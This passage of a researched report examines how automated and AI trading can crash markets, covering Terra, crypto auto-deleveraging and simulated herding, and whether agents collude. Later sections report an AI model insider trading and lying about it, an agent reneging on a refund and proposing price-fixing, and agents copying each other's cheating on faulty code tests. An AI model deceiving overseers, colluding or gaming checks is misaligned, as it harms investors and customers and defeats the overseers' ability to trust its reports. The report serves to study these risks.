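The Terra blockchain had a stablecoin, UST, which was meant to be worth $1, and a linked token, LUNA, whose price moved freely. The largest stablecoins are backed by assets such as US government debt, but UST relied on a smart contract that would exchange 1 UST for $1 worth of newly created LUNA, or the other way round. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for $1 of LUNA and sell the LUNA for a 2-cent profit. Their buying was supposed to push UST back to $1.

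The arrangement needed buyers for the new LUNA. The lower its price, the more LUNA the contract had to create for each UST:

| Price of LUNA | New LUNA for 1 UST | New LUNA for 1 billion UST |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.01 | 10 million |
| $10 | 0.1 | 100 million |
| $1 | 1 | 1 billion |
| $0.01 | 100 | 100 billion |
| $0.0001 | 10,000 | 10 trillion |

About 350 million LUNA existed on 9 May 2022, according to yyctrader's *Terra Temporarily Halts Blockchain To Prevent Governance Attack*. Redeeming a billion UST would have added about 3% to that supply with LUNA at $100, but would have nearly quadrupled it with LUNA at $1. People who redeemed UST usually wanted to sell the LUNA they received. Their selling lowered its price, so the contract created more LUNA for each UST the next person redeemed.

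By then there were 18.5 billion UST. Liu, Makarov and Schoar's *Anatomy of a Run* traced most of the demand to Anchor, a lending program on Terra that paid about 19.5% interest. Terraform Labs, which developed Terra, was subsidising that rate. On 7 May two large accounts withdrew nearly 400 million UST from Anchor. Other large holders could see this on the public ledger and soon followed. Terraform and an associated foundation spent about $2.5 billion trying to support the two tokens, but UST fell to 75 cents late on 9 May.

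The contract did charge a fee to slow redemptions, which rose with their volume. The fee deterred many holders, but it became less effective as the panic grew. When UST traded at 75 cents, a trader could redeem one, pay a 20% fee, receive 80 cents' worth of LUNA and make 5 cents, as long as LUNA's price held until the trader sold it. Between 7 and 13 May, users redeemed 7.42 billion UST. The supply of LUNA rose from under 1 billion on 11 May to 5.89 trillion on 13 May, when each LUNA was worth about a millionth of a dollar.

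Terra's validators, the operators who added transactions to its ledger, could halt the whole blockchain by agreeing to stop. They first did so on 12 May, five days after the run began, because an attacker might have bought control of the blockchain and everything on it, not because of the holders' losses. Each LUNA token could carry a vote on how to run Terra. At April's peak price of $119, 350 million LUNA would have cost over $40 billion. By 12 May, there were nearly 34 billion LUNA at about 2 cents each, or less than $700 million in total.

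The halt lasted about two hours. According to The Block's *Terra says it has halted blockchain for second time in 24 hours*, developers restarted Terra with staking disabled, which kept buyers of cheap LUNA from using it to vote. The validators stopped the chain again about eight hours later, going by the times Forkast gave. UST was then worth around 19 cents.

An earlier rescue may have encouraged people to wait. UST had also lost its peg in May 2021, but at most 2.5 billion UST existed then, so Terraform could buy enough to restore the price. The SEC later alleged that a trading firm had secretly helped. Investors who were unaware of this took the recovery as proof that the design worked. Halting the chain early in the 2022 collapse would have limited the growth of LUNA's supply, but it would also have trapped everyone who still held UST on Terra.

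Nobody could reverse Terra's losses as Ethereum's users had reversed theirs. Much of the money had gone to holders who sold early, so there was no thief's account to take it back from. Much of the selling also took place on outside exchanges, whose records Terra's validators could not change. Liu and colleagues found that accounts with more than 10 million UST lost 26% on average, while those with under 1,000 lost 76%.

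### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Many crypto traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency such as bitcoin and never expire. Exchanges offer these contracts with high leverage, so the exchanges need a way to close losing bets before the trader's money runs out. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange's software automatically sells (liquidates) the position after a 9% fall.

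That leaves $100 to spare if the software finds a buyer at once. If the price has fallen 12% by the time it finds one, the loss is $1,200, and the trader has only $1,000. The other $200 is owed to someone who correctly bet on a fall. The exchange normally pays it from an insurance fund. If the fund is not enough, the exchange closes some of the winning bets early and uses part of their profits to cover the gap. This is called auto-deleveraging.

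Most large exchanges decide which profitable traders lose their positions first by multiplying each trader's percentage profit by their leverage, as *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) explains. A trader with a 50% profit at ten times leverage scores 5 and loses the position before one with an 80% profit at two times leverage, who scores 1.6. A trader who opened a position to protect coins bought elsewhere could lose that protection during a crash.

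Traditional clearinghouses also share out losses, but they have more time and can settle disputes in court. Crypto traders are often anonymous and can withdraw within moments. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an exchange waited to decide who should pay, customers might all try to leave first. The exchange therefore applies a published rule immediately, and the result is final.

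On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and crypto prices plunged. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in roughly a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that at least 1.6 million accounts had positions liquidated. CoinGecko recorded $3.21 billion of liquidations in the worst minute.

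The $19 billion in crypto liquidations is the full size of the bets, most of it borrowed. An analyst quoted in PulseWire's *$19B Crypto Liquidations Didn’t Mean $19B in Losses* estimated that traders actually lost between $1 billion and several billion. At ten times leverage, traders would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money for $19 billion of positions, so the estimate is plausible.

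CryptoSlate's *Weekend 'Crypto Black Friday' liquidation cascade* reported that Hyperliquid, an exchange with public records, accounted for over $10 billion of the total liquidations. Between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, Hyperliquid repeatedly used auto-deleveraging, which designers had meant to be used once, as a last resort. Chitra estimates that the exchange took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall.

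The software did what the exchanges had built it to do, too quickly for a person to decide anything. Crypto markets also lack the automatic trading halts that share markets have. An exchange's managers could have suspended trading on their own platform, but prices would have kept moving elsewhere while customers of the suspended exchange were unable to close their positions. People in the industry still disagree about the cause. The head of one exchange, OKX, blamed marketing campaigns by its rival Binance for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe.

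### Noticing, stopping and reversing

| | Time until people noticed | Who could stop it | Time until they did | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | None after the opening, but staff missed e-mails sent up to 89 minutes earlier | The firm alone | About 45 minutes | None that spared Knight the $460 million loss |
| The DAO | Less than a day | Most of Ethereum's miners, acting together | 33 days | Yes, on the main ledger |
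| Terra | Hours | Validators, acting together | Five days | No |
| October 2025 | Minutes | Each exchange, on its own platform only | No general halt | No, auto-deleveraging was final |

Faster detection would have helped Knight, whose staff could have fixed the server before the market opened, but it would have made little difference in the other cases. Terra's holders, for example, could watch the run as it happened, which only made them leave sooner.

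Clear authority was not enough either, since Knight needed nobody's permission to disconnect its router and still took 45 minutes. Ethereum's users had no one in charge, but they recovered the money because a waiting period kept the thief from spending the stolen ether immediately. A similar delay on large payments by AI agents would give people a chance to catch mistakes and thefts. It would be much less useful for trading, where a seller who has to wait may get a far worse price.

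Transactions also become harder to reverse as the money passes to more people. Ethereum's users could take the ether back from one thief, but undoing Knight's trades would have meant taking shares or profits from thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Some of them would already have made further trades relying on the first ones.

On the day of The DAO theft, Buterin advised developers to keep less than about $10 million in any one contract until they had better ways of preventing bugs. Such a cap limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw. Sirer now expects AI systems to find these flaws faster than people can fix them, which would make caps and delays more useful than they were in 2016.

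## Can agents that each work as intended crash a market together?

In simulated markets, agents that each work as intended can crash a market together. Knight's router did harm because it was faulty, but a group of agents can do harm even when none of them is. Suppose 400 people each own 300 shares in the same company, and each has an agent that sells when the outlook turns bad. If one agent sells on worrying news, it has done its job and the price hardly moves. If all 400 sell within a few minutes, they put 120,000 shares on the market, and most of the people get a much worse price than if their agents had waited.

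Herding means many traders doing the same thing at once, whether they copy each other or reach the same conclusion separately. Almost all the evidence on herding by AI agents comes from simulations and laboratory experiments, because few agents are allowed to trade on their own yet.

### What makes agents trade alike

The most obvious cause of such a crash is that the agents share a model. Agents built on the same model tend to answer the same question in the same way, even if they never communicate. The quantitative funds that lost money together in August 2007 had a similar problem because they had based their models on the same data.

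Agents that share a model can still trade differently. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market and told language-model agents to act as value investors, market makers or momentum traders, who buy what has been rising. The agents stuck to their instructions even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of traders, prices moved towards what the shares were worth, formed bubbles or reacted too little to news. Different instructions could therefore put copies of one model on opposite sides of a trade. This protection against identical trades disappears if thousands of customers give their agents the same popular instructions. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike to certain market conditions and make those conditions worse.

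Agents on different models can still agree because they read the same news and prices. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily buy, hold or sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a buy or sell call on the same stock, all three calls were buys 97% of the time in calm markets and nearly 96% of the time after the market had fallen. Those figures exclude days when any model's call was a hold, and over a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were sells, so the models disagreed more often than the figures suggest. Their shared tendency to buy could feed a bubble but would not by itself start a crash.

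Losses can make agents sell together even if they share neither a model nor a news feed. Selling lowers prices, and the resulting losses lead to more selling, as in the 1987 crash. If a headline starts the selling, these losses can cause agents that never saw it to sell too, so the selling can continue after the agents that read the headline have sold.

### How many independent agents a crowd is worth

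If agents made independent mistakes, many of the mistakes would cancel out, because some agents would sell when others bought. Correlated mistakes don't cancel. A standard formula gives the number of independent agents whose average decision would vary as much as the average decision of the actual group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their decisions, which is 0 if the decisions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula compares two variances, which measure spread. If every agent's decisions vary equally, the average of n independent decisions has 1/n of the variance of a single decision. The average of n correlated decisions has (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n of that variance, which is larger.

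| Correlation (r) | 10 agents count as | 400 agents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.68, ten agents count as about 1.4 independent agents, and 400 or even a million count as about 1.5. With a correlation of only 0.05, 400 agents count as about 19.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They used the same formula with almost the same correlation (0.70 in their main test and 0.68 on average for copies of one model), so their result is not independent confirmation. They measured whether agents got the same quiz questions wrong, not whether the agents bought and sold together, and they mostly used small models. The 0.68 is therefore only a stand-in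 for the correlation of real trading decisions, which could be higher or lower.

Their experiment does show that adding copies of the same agent can do little to improve accuracy. Ten agents betting in a simulated market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone, and 40 agents did no better either. Using different models cut the correlation between agents to 0.40. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to the stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In the largest model they tested, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

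Better models may also be more alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more similar when both models in a pair were more capable, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had built both. They estimate that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half the variance, roughly what averaging two independent traders would achieve. The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

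The mix of models that firms install can differ from the mix behind actual trades. If half of all agents run on one model and half on another, but only one model reacts to a piece of news, all the resulting trades come from that model. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) therefore recommends measuring diversity among the decisions that reach the market.

Estimating how far a price would fall requires combining the effective number with a model of how much selling the market can absorb, because agents that think alike can't crash a market if they own few shares.

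### Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, fed the trading decisions of real AI models into such a market. They first rated 15 trading agents described in published papers. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the AI model to respond, and none had its agents check both a news item's source and whether a second source confirmed it. Seven of the 15 had released code, and none of it enforced a limit on positions or losses outside the model. These were research prototypes, and none of the released code could send an order to a broker, so a firm that deployed one might add the missing limits itself.

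Wang and Saxena then asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what to do with 300 shares in a range of market conditions, 324 times each. After a false headline about the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. Luna held back on two hoaxes that had moved real markets, usually because the news was unconfirmed, but all three models always sold on a third.

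The models differed much more when only the price changed. Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold. A group that mixes these models would act diversely in this situation but almost uniformly in another, and a single average correlation would not show the difference.

The simulated market trades one stock, worth a constant $100 a share, for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, and liquidity shrinks as price swings get larger. Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, a widely used design, takes to make a decision. The agents act at different moments and buy or sell as often as the real models did in the same conditions. Wang and Saxena simulated up to 800 agents but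 tested the controls mainly with 400.

In an experiment imitating the flash crash of 2010, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without agents, the price fell 9.2% and recovered within minutes. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it fell 17.3%, because those agents sold once they were losing money. With Gemini agents it fell 10.8%, and Luna agents made no difference. With a mixture of all three models, it fell 12.8%.

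With 400 agents, the false headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in every run, whichever model the agents used. With DeepSeek, 100 agents caused a crash in 2% of runs and 200 agents in 92%. The risk rose steeply because the agents all sold within about four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under different controls.

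| | False headline | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

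The exchange pause copies a rule that US exchanges apply to the shares of large companies. The price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents sold gradually enough for the average to fall along with the price.

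Suppose a share falls from $100 to $92 at a steady $2 a minute. After four minutes, its average price over the last five minutes is $96.80, so the limit, 5% below that average, is $91.96. The price has dropped 8% without reaching the limit. If it had dropped that far in a few seconds, the average would have stayed close to $100, and the limit near $95 would have stopped the fall. The 2010-sized crash was steep enough to trigger a pause about twice per run. The pauses reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it.

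The automatic halt worked better because it reacted to much smaller moves. Without waiting for the AI model, it froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a one-minute fall more than three times the market's typical movement in calm conditions. Requiring a second source stopped the agents from acting on the false headline but did not stop them from selling in response to prices. This requirement also had to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of the 400, 88% of the headline runs still crashed.

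The hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. They kept the agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash, but they took effect too late in some of the headline runs, where agents sold before they had lost anything. It mattered a great deal that the loss limit stopped the agent from trading instead of selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold automatically at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, as with portfolio insurance.

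The automatic halt also freezes agents when the market is calm. In a calm hour, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. In runs where the share's value dropped by 8%, the halt and hard limits still let the price fall, and it ended close to the new value. Without controls, agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, so many of their owners sold for far too little.

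### Evidence that AI agents herd less than people

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found less herding among AI models than among people. It repeated, with AI models, a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset that could be worth 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could also see what earlier traders had done. Herding meant buying regardless of the signal because others had been buying.

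Four language models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models traded one way regardless of their signals in 9% and 0% of decisions, compared with 19% and 12% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

Some of this independence was a mistake. Hansen and Lee (2026), in later slides on *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe a round in which earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on average after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would sell on a bad signal. But it didn't account for the evidence from the earlier purchases, which raised the asset's average value to 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying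 was the better choice either way. When Hansen and Lee guided the models on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, compared with about 6% for people without such guidance. Firms that use agents to make money would have a strong reason to provide that guidance.

The experiment also gave each agent its own signal. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the work, Haoyang Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asked what would count as private information in a real market. If a thousand agents read the same report, each can rely on its own reading, ignore what the others do and still sell when they do. Hansen and Lee said they had not studied what happens when many traders use the same model. Their results are good evidence that AI agents copy each other less than people do, but do not contradict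 Wang and Saxena, whose agents never copied anyone.

Other experiments suggest that agents can make prices more accurate. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of market that tends to produce bubbles and crashes when people trade in it. When only language models traded, prices mostly stayed near the asset's fundamental value, although the agents' final results were more alike than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also used a classic laboratory auction, but it reported that agents had pronounced human-like habits, which together produced familiar market-wide patterns.

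In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, the price followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. Agreement between agents helps or harms a market depending on whether they are right, so a test with accurate information cannot rule out a crash.

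Market stress might also change how agents behave. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more during periods of stress.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Wang and Saxena's results depend heavily on how the agents sell. When each agent decided at its own pace, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 did in 97%. When agents split each sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 did. Real agents would probably vary in pace, and many would hand a large sale to an execution algorithm that splits it up. They could also look for confirmation of a headline, which the models in the tests could not do, and some would need a person's approval before selling. All of this would raise the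 number of agents needed to cause a crash.

In other ways the simulated market is safer than a real one. Its value traders never run out of money or become afraid to buy, so the price can always recover. Real buyers may pull back, as some seem to have done in August 2007. The simulated agents also trade without borrowed money, so no lender can force them to sell, and the market has only one stock, so losses cannot spread to other stocks.

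The size of the market probably matters most. In the simulation, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, roughly as it would in a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents for the false headline to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is only about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood's customers had opened for their own agents by September 2026. But those agents would all have to trade the same stock using the same model, and each would need to own $30,000 of it, or $45 million in total. Most customers presumably invest less than that and spread it over several stocks.

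Such a crash is therefore most plausible, for now, in a small company's shares or a crypto token popular with people who use agents. For the whole market to fall this way, large funds would have to give agents far more authority than they have so far. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents to work mainly under human supervision in the near term and argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them.

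The direction of Wang and Saxena's results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. They changed one feature of the simulation at a time, including the agents' speed, the depth of the market and the mix of models. In all 15 settings, 400 agents deepened the 2010-sized crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the automatic halt and hard limits together kept the price within about one point of its path without agents. But all 15 settings share the simplifications of the same simulated market. Project Logos, the Bank of England's experiment with simulated markets, could at least show whether a differently built market behaves the same way.

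The evidence from real trading is only suggestive so far. Zhang cites research which found that orders for shares in hard-to-assess companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's public launch, as they would if many traders were relying on the same models. Hardly any AI agents were trading at the time, so it is more likely that many people had asked the same chatbot.

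## Can trading agents learn to collude, manipulate prices or deceive?

In simulations, learning systems have kept their profits high by not competing hard with each other, and AI models have broken rules and lied about it. The case that agents would also learn to manipulate prices is still mostly theoretical. These behaviours differ from the herding in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, where no agent considered what the others might do next.

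### Why it can pay to hold back

Collusion usually means a secret agreement between competitors to compete less. Competitors can also compete less without agreeing to or even communicating, if each learns that competing harder will only make the others do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Suppose two traders, A and B, have each worked out that a share priced at $10 is really worth $11.20. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the price that results from their combined orders. Each can buy either 3,000 or 4,000 shares, with these profits:

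| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 3,000 | A $1,800, B $1,800 | A $1,500, B $2,000 |
| A buys 4,000 | A $2,000, B $1,500 | A $1,600, B $1,600 |

If both buy 3,000 shares, the price rises to $10.60 and each makes 60 cents a share. If both buy 4,000, it rises to $10.80 and each makes 40 cents a share. A trader who expects to meet the other only once makes more by buying 4,000, whichever amount the other buys. So both buy 4,000 and make $1,600 each, although each would have made $1,800 if both had bought 3,000.

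The result can change if the traders face the same opportunity repeatedly. Suppose each trader buys 3,000 shares until the other buys 4,000, and from then on always buys 4,000. The first to buy 4,000 earns an extra $200 once but loses $200 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always p, the expected later loss is $200 × p ÷ (1 − p), which is more than $200 when p is above one half. Two traders who will probably meet again should therefore keep buying 3,000, even if they have never communicated. Sellers then get $10.60 a share instead of $10.80, and the price is further from the share's value.

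In most markets A can see the price but not which orders are B's. If the price reaches $10.70, B may have bought 4,000 shares, or someone else may have bought 1,000. A can still retaliate whenever the price moves too far, but the more random trading there is, the more often A will punish B for trades B didn't make.

### Two routes to collusive profits

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning systems would find such a strategy on their own. In each round of their simulated market, a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and a large group of other investors responds to the price but not to information about the asset. A market maker sets the price, weighing the cost of holding the asset against the risk of pricing it wrongly.

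The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a score for every possible order in each situation it can distinguish, and updates the score using the profit from that order. It usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. The programs stored only the previous round's price and asset value. They could not send messages and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they earned higher profits than competing traders would have made.

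The trading programs learned to collude in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and prices reflected information poorly. The programs traded cautiously until the price moved far from its usual collusive level, then traded aggressively as punishment, which cut everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

With more random trading, or with prices that followed the asset's value closely, the threat of punishment no longer worked. The programs still held back because they had learned badly, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity". In the example above, suppose B buys 3,000 shares and random trading moves the price up or down by 50 cents. An order for 4,000 shares earns A either nothing or $4,000, an average of $2,000. An order for 3,000 earns $300 or $3,300, an average of $1,800.

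The larger order is better on average, but a program that happens to earn nothing from it may give it a low score and rarely try it again, so the score stays too low. A program that happens to earn $4,000 may score the order too high, but it keeps placing large orders and soon earns nothing on one, which lowers the score. If all the programs wrongly give up on large orders, they all trade cautiously and make more money than if they had learned correctly.

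Both routes to collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. The extra profit came mainly from the investors who ignored information when collusion relied on punishment, and mainly from the noise traders when it resulted from biased learning.

Researchers can tell these routes apart by making one program deviate from the shared behavior and checking whether the others retaliate. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) used this kind of test on programs that set the prices of goods. The program it tested lowered its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's increase, as a program that had learned to punish and forgive would.

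### Would it work outside a simulation?

Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept. Other investors lose money under both routes, but Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" because the study itself rules out any agreement, communication or intent. That objection is reasonable for the second route, where the programs make the same mistake without responding to each other, but weaker for the first, where they retaliate against anyone who competes.

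A more practical objection is that simple Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, may need hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a real market would change long before they finished. Newer methods weaken this objection. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion* cites work by Frick (2026) in which a more modern learning method reached prices above the competitive level after much less training.

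Language models may collude without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. Within a few hundred rounds, they settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans showed concern about price wars. In another experiment, in *Institutional AI* (2026), language models running simulated firms divided a market by specialising in different products, without sending each other messages.

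These experiments involved selling goods, where each seller can usually see its rivals' prices. A trader in a busy share market sees a price that thousands of people have influenced, so it has much less evidence of whether a rival has stopped colluding.

Collusion also gets harder with more competitors. Dou and colleagues found that punishment supports more collusion when fewer informed speculators are trading. In the example above, if traders can choose any order size, two traders will hold back only if the chance of another round is above about 53%. For ten traders, it must be above about 75%. Even the higher threshold would not stop firms that trade with each other thousands of times a day. A newcomer who ignores the unspoken arrangement is probably a bigger threat to it than the number of traders.

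Dou and colleagues also gave every program in their simulations the same algorithm and settings. They say this helped both kinds of collusion but was not necessary for either. They expect real traders to become similar too, partly because firms may build on the same underlying models.

Dou and colleagues also argue that no firm would want to upgrade to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and almost all profit would disappear. This is hard to believe, because a firm that upgrades first makes more money until the others catch up, and trading firms have competed on speed for decades. Collusion that depends on every firm's algorithm learning badly therefore looks less durable than collusion that depends on punishment, because a firm with a better algorithm would still have to fear being punished.

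### Breaking rules and hiding it

In the best-known test of deception in trading, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a portfolio for a simulated company that badly needed profits, and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), writing for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, note that the model had been instructed to comply with securities law. In some runs it traded on the tip anyway and then lied about its reasons. The test shows that an AI model can behave this way, but because GPT-4 is now an old model, the results don't show how often current models would.

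In later tests, models ran whole businesses. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described how Claude Opus 4.6 managed a simulated vending-machine business. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. When it competed with other models, it proposed that they all charge the same prices, which is ordinary price-fixing with messages and an agreement. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the test is better evidence of how agents behave when given a careless goal than of how they behave under sensible instructions. But many trading firms might give an agent a similar goal.

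### How cheating spreads between agents

A firm that tests one agent at a time may also miss misconduct that appears only in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether agents copy each other's cheating. The tasks were programming problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about markets.

Each problem came with tests of the agent's code, including one faulty test that any correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test required. In most experiments, agents could look at a record of their teammates' code. An automated check marked each piece of code as accepted if it passed all the visible tests and rejected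 otherwise.

These results come from several of the experiments, all with agents running GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
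| Saw an unmarked cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| Saw an accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |

Agents sometimes cheated without an example to copy. When told in their instructions that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated one round after the planted cheat, and 30% did after three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds.

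Cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

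Something similar could happen at a trading firm whose agents share a record of past trades. If an agent breaks a rule, makes money and passes the firm's automatic checks, its trade will be recorded as a success. Nobody has tested whether other trading agents would copy it. But the results suggest that a firm should check trades against the rules before recording them as successes, since a rejected cheat that stayed visible still led a third of agents to cheat. Agents at rival firms would be less exposed to this risk, because they can see how each other's trades affect prices but not the reasoning or rules behind them.

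### Agents that profit from turmoil

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has given the fullest argument that agents might learn to make crashes worse. His speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, May 2024) distinguishes traders who look for mispriced assets from traders who try to predict what others will buy and sell. If a share is already cheap but a large fund is about to be forced to sell it, the second kind of trader sells too, and pushes the price further below its true value.

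The first section's order book shows how an agent could also learn to profit by triggering forced sales. Suppose several indebted funds have to sell if the price drops to $9.80. An agent borrows 500 shares and sells 200 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.95, for a total of $4,983. The best remaining offer to buy is now $9.80, so the funds start selling. If their sales take the price to $9.50, the agent can buy back the 500 shares for $4,750 and keep $233. Training that rewards profit would make the agent more likely to do this again, even though nobody had mentioned the funds or asked for a crash.

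Hall worries that an agent could learn from many such episodes that unstable markets offer the biggest profits, and so learn to amplify any shock. The firm might see nothing wrong on normal days, when there is no shock to amplify. People have the same incentive, as the traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 showed, but they usually know that deliberately causing a crash could send them to prison.

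This was a thought experiment about future systems, and Hall said he was not describing anything he saw in the market. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that trading firms mostly used simple statistical models for narrow jobs such as reading the order book. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

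Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026, in a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The simulations support his warning about collusion, but the possibility that an agent could learn to deepen a crash on purpose still rests mostly on an argument about incentives.

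### Why intent is hard to prove

The laws against this kind of conduct often depend on intent. A spoofing charge, for example, requires that the trader planned to cancel the orders. Market makers legitimately cancel most of their orders, so a record of cancelled orders does not prove spoofing. In Navinder Sarao's case, the authorities had his program for placing false orders and, eventually, his admission.

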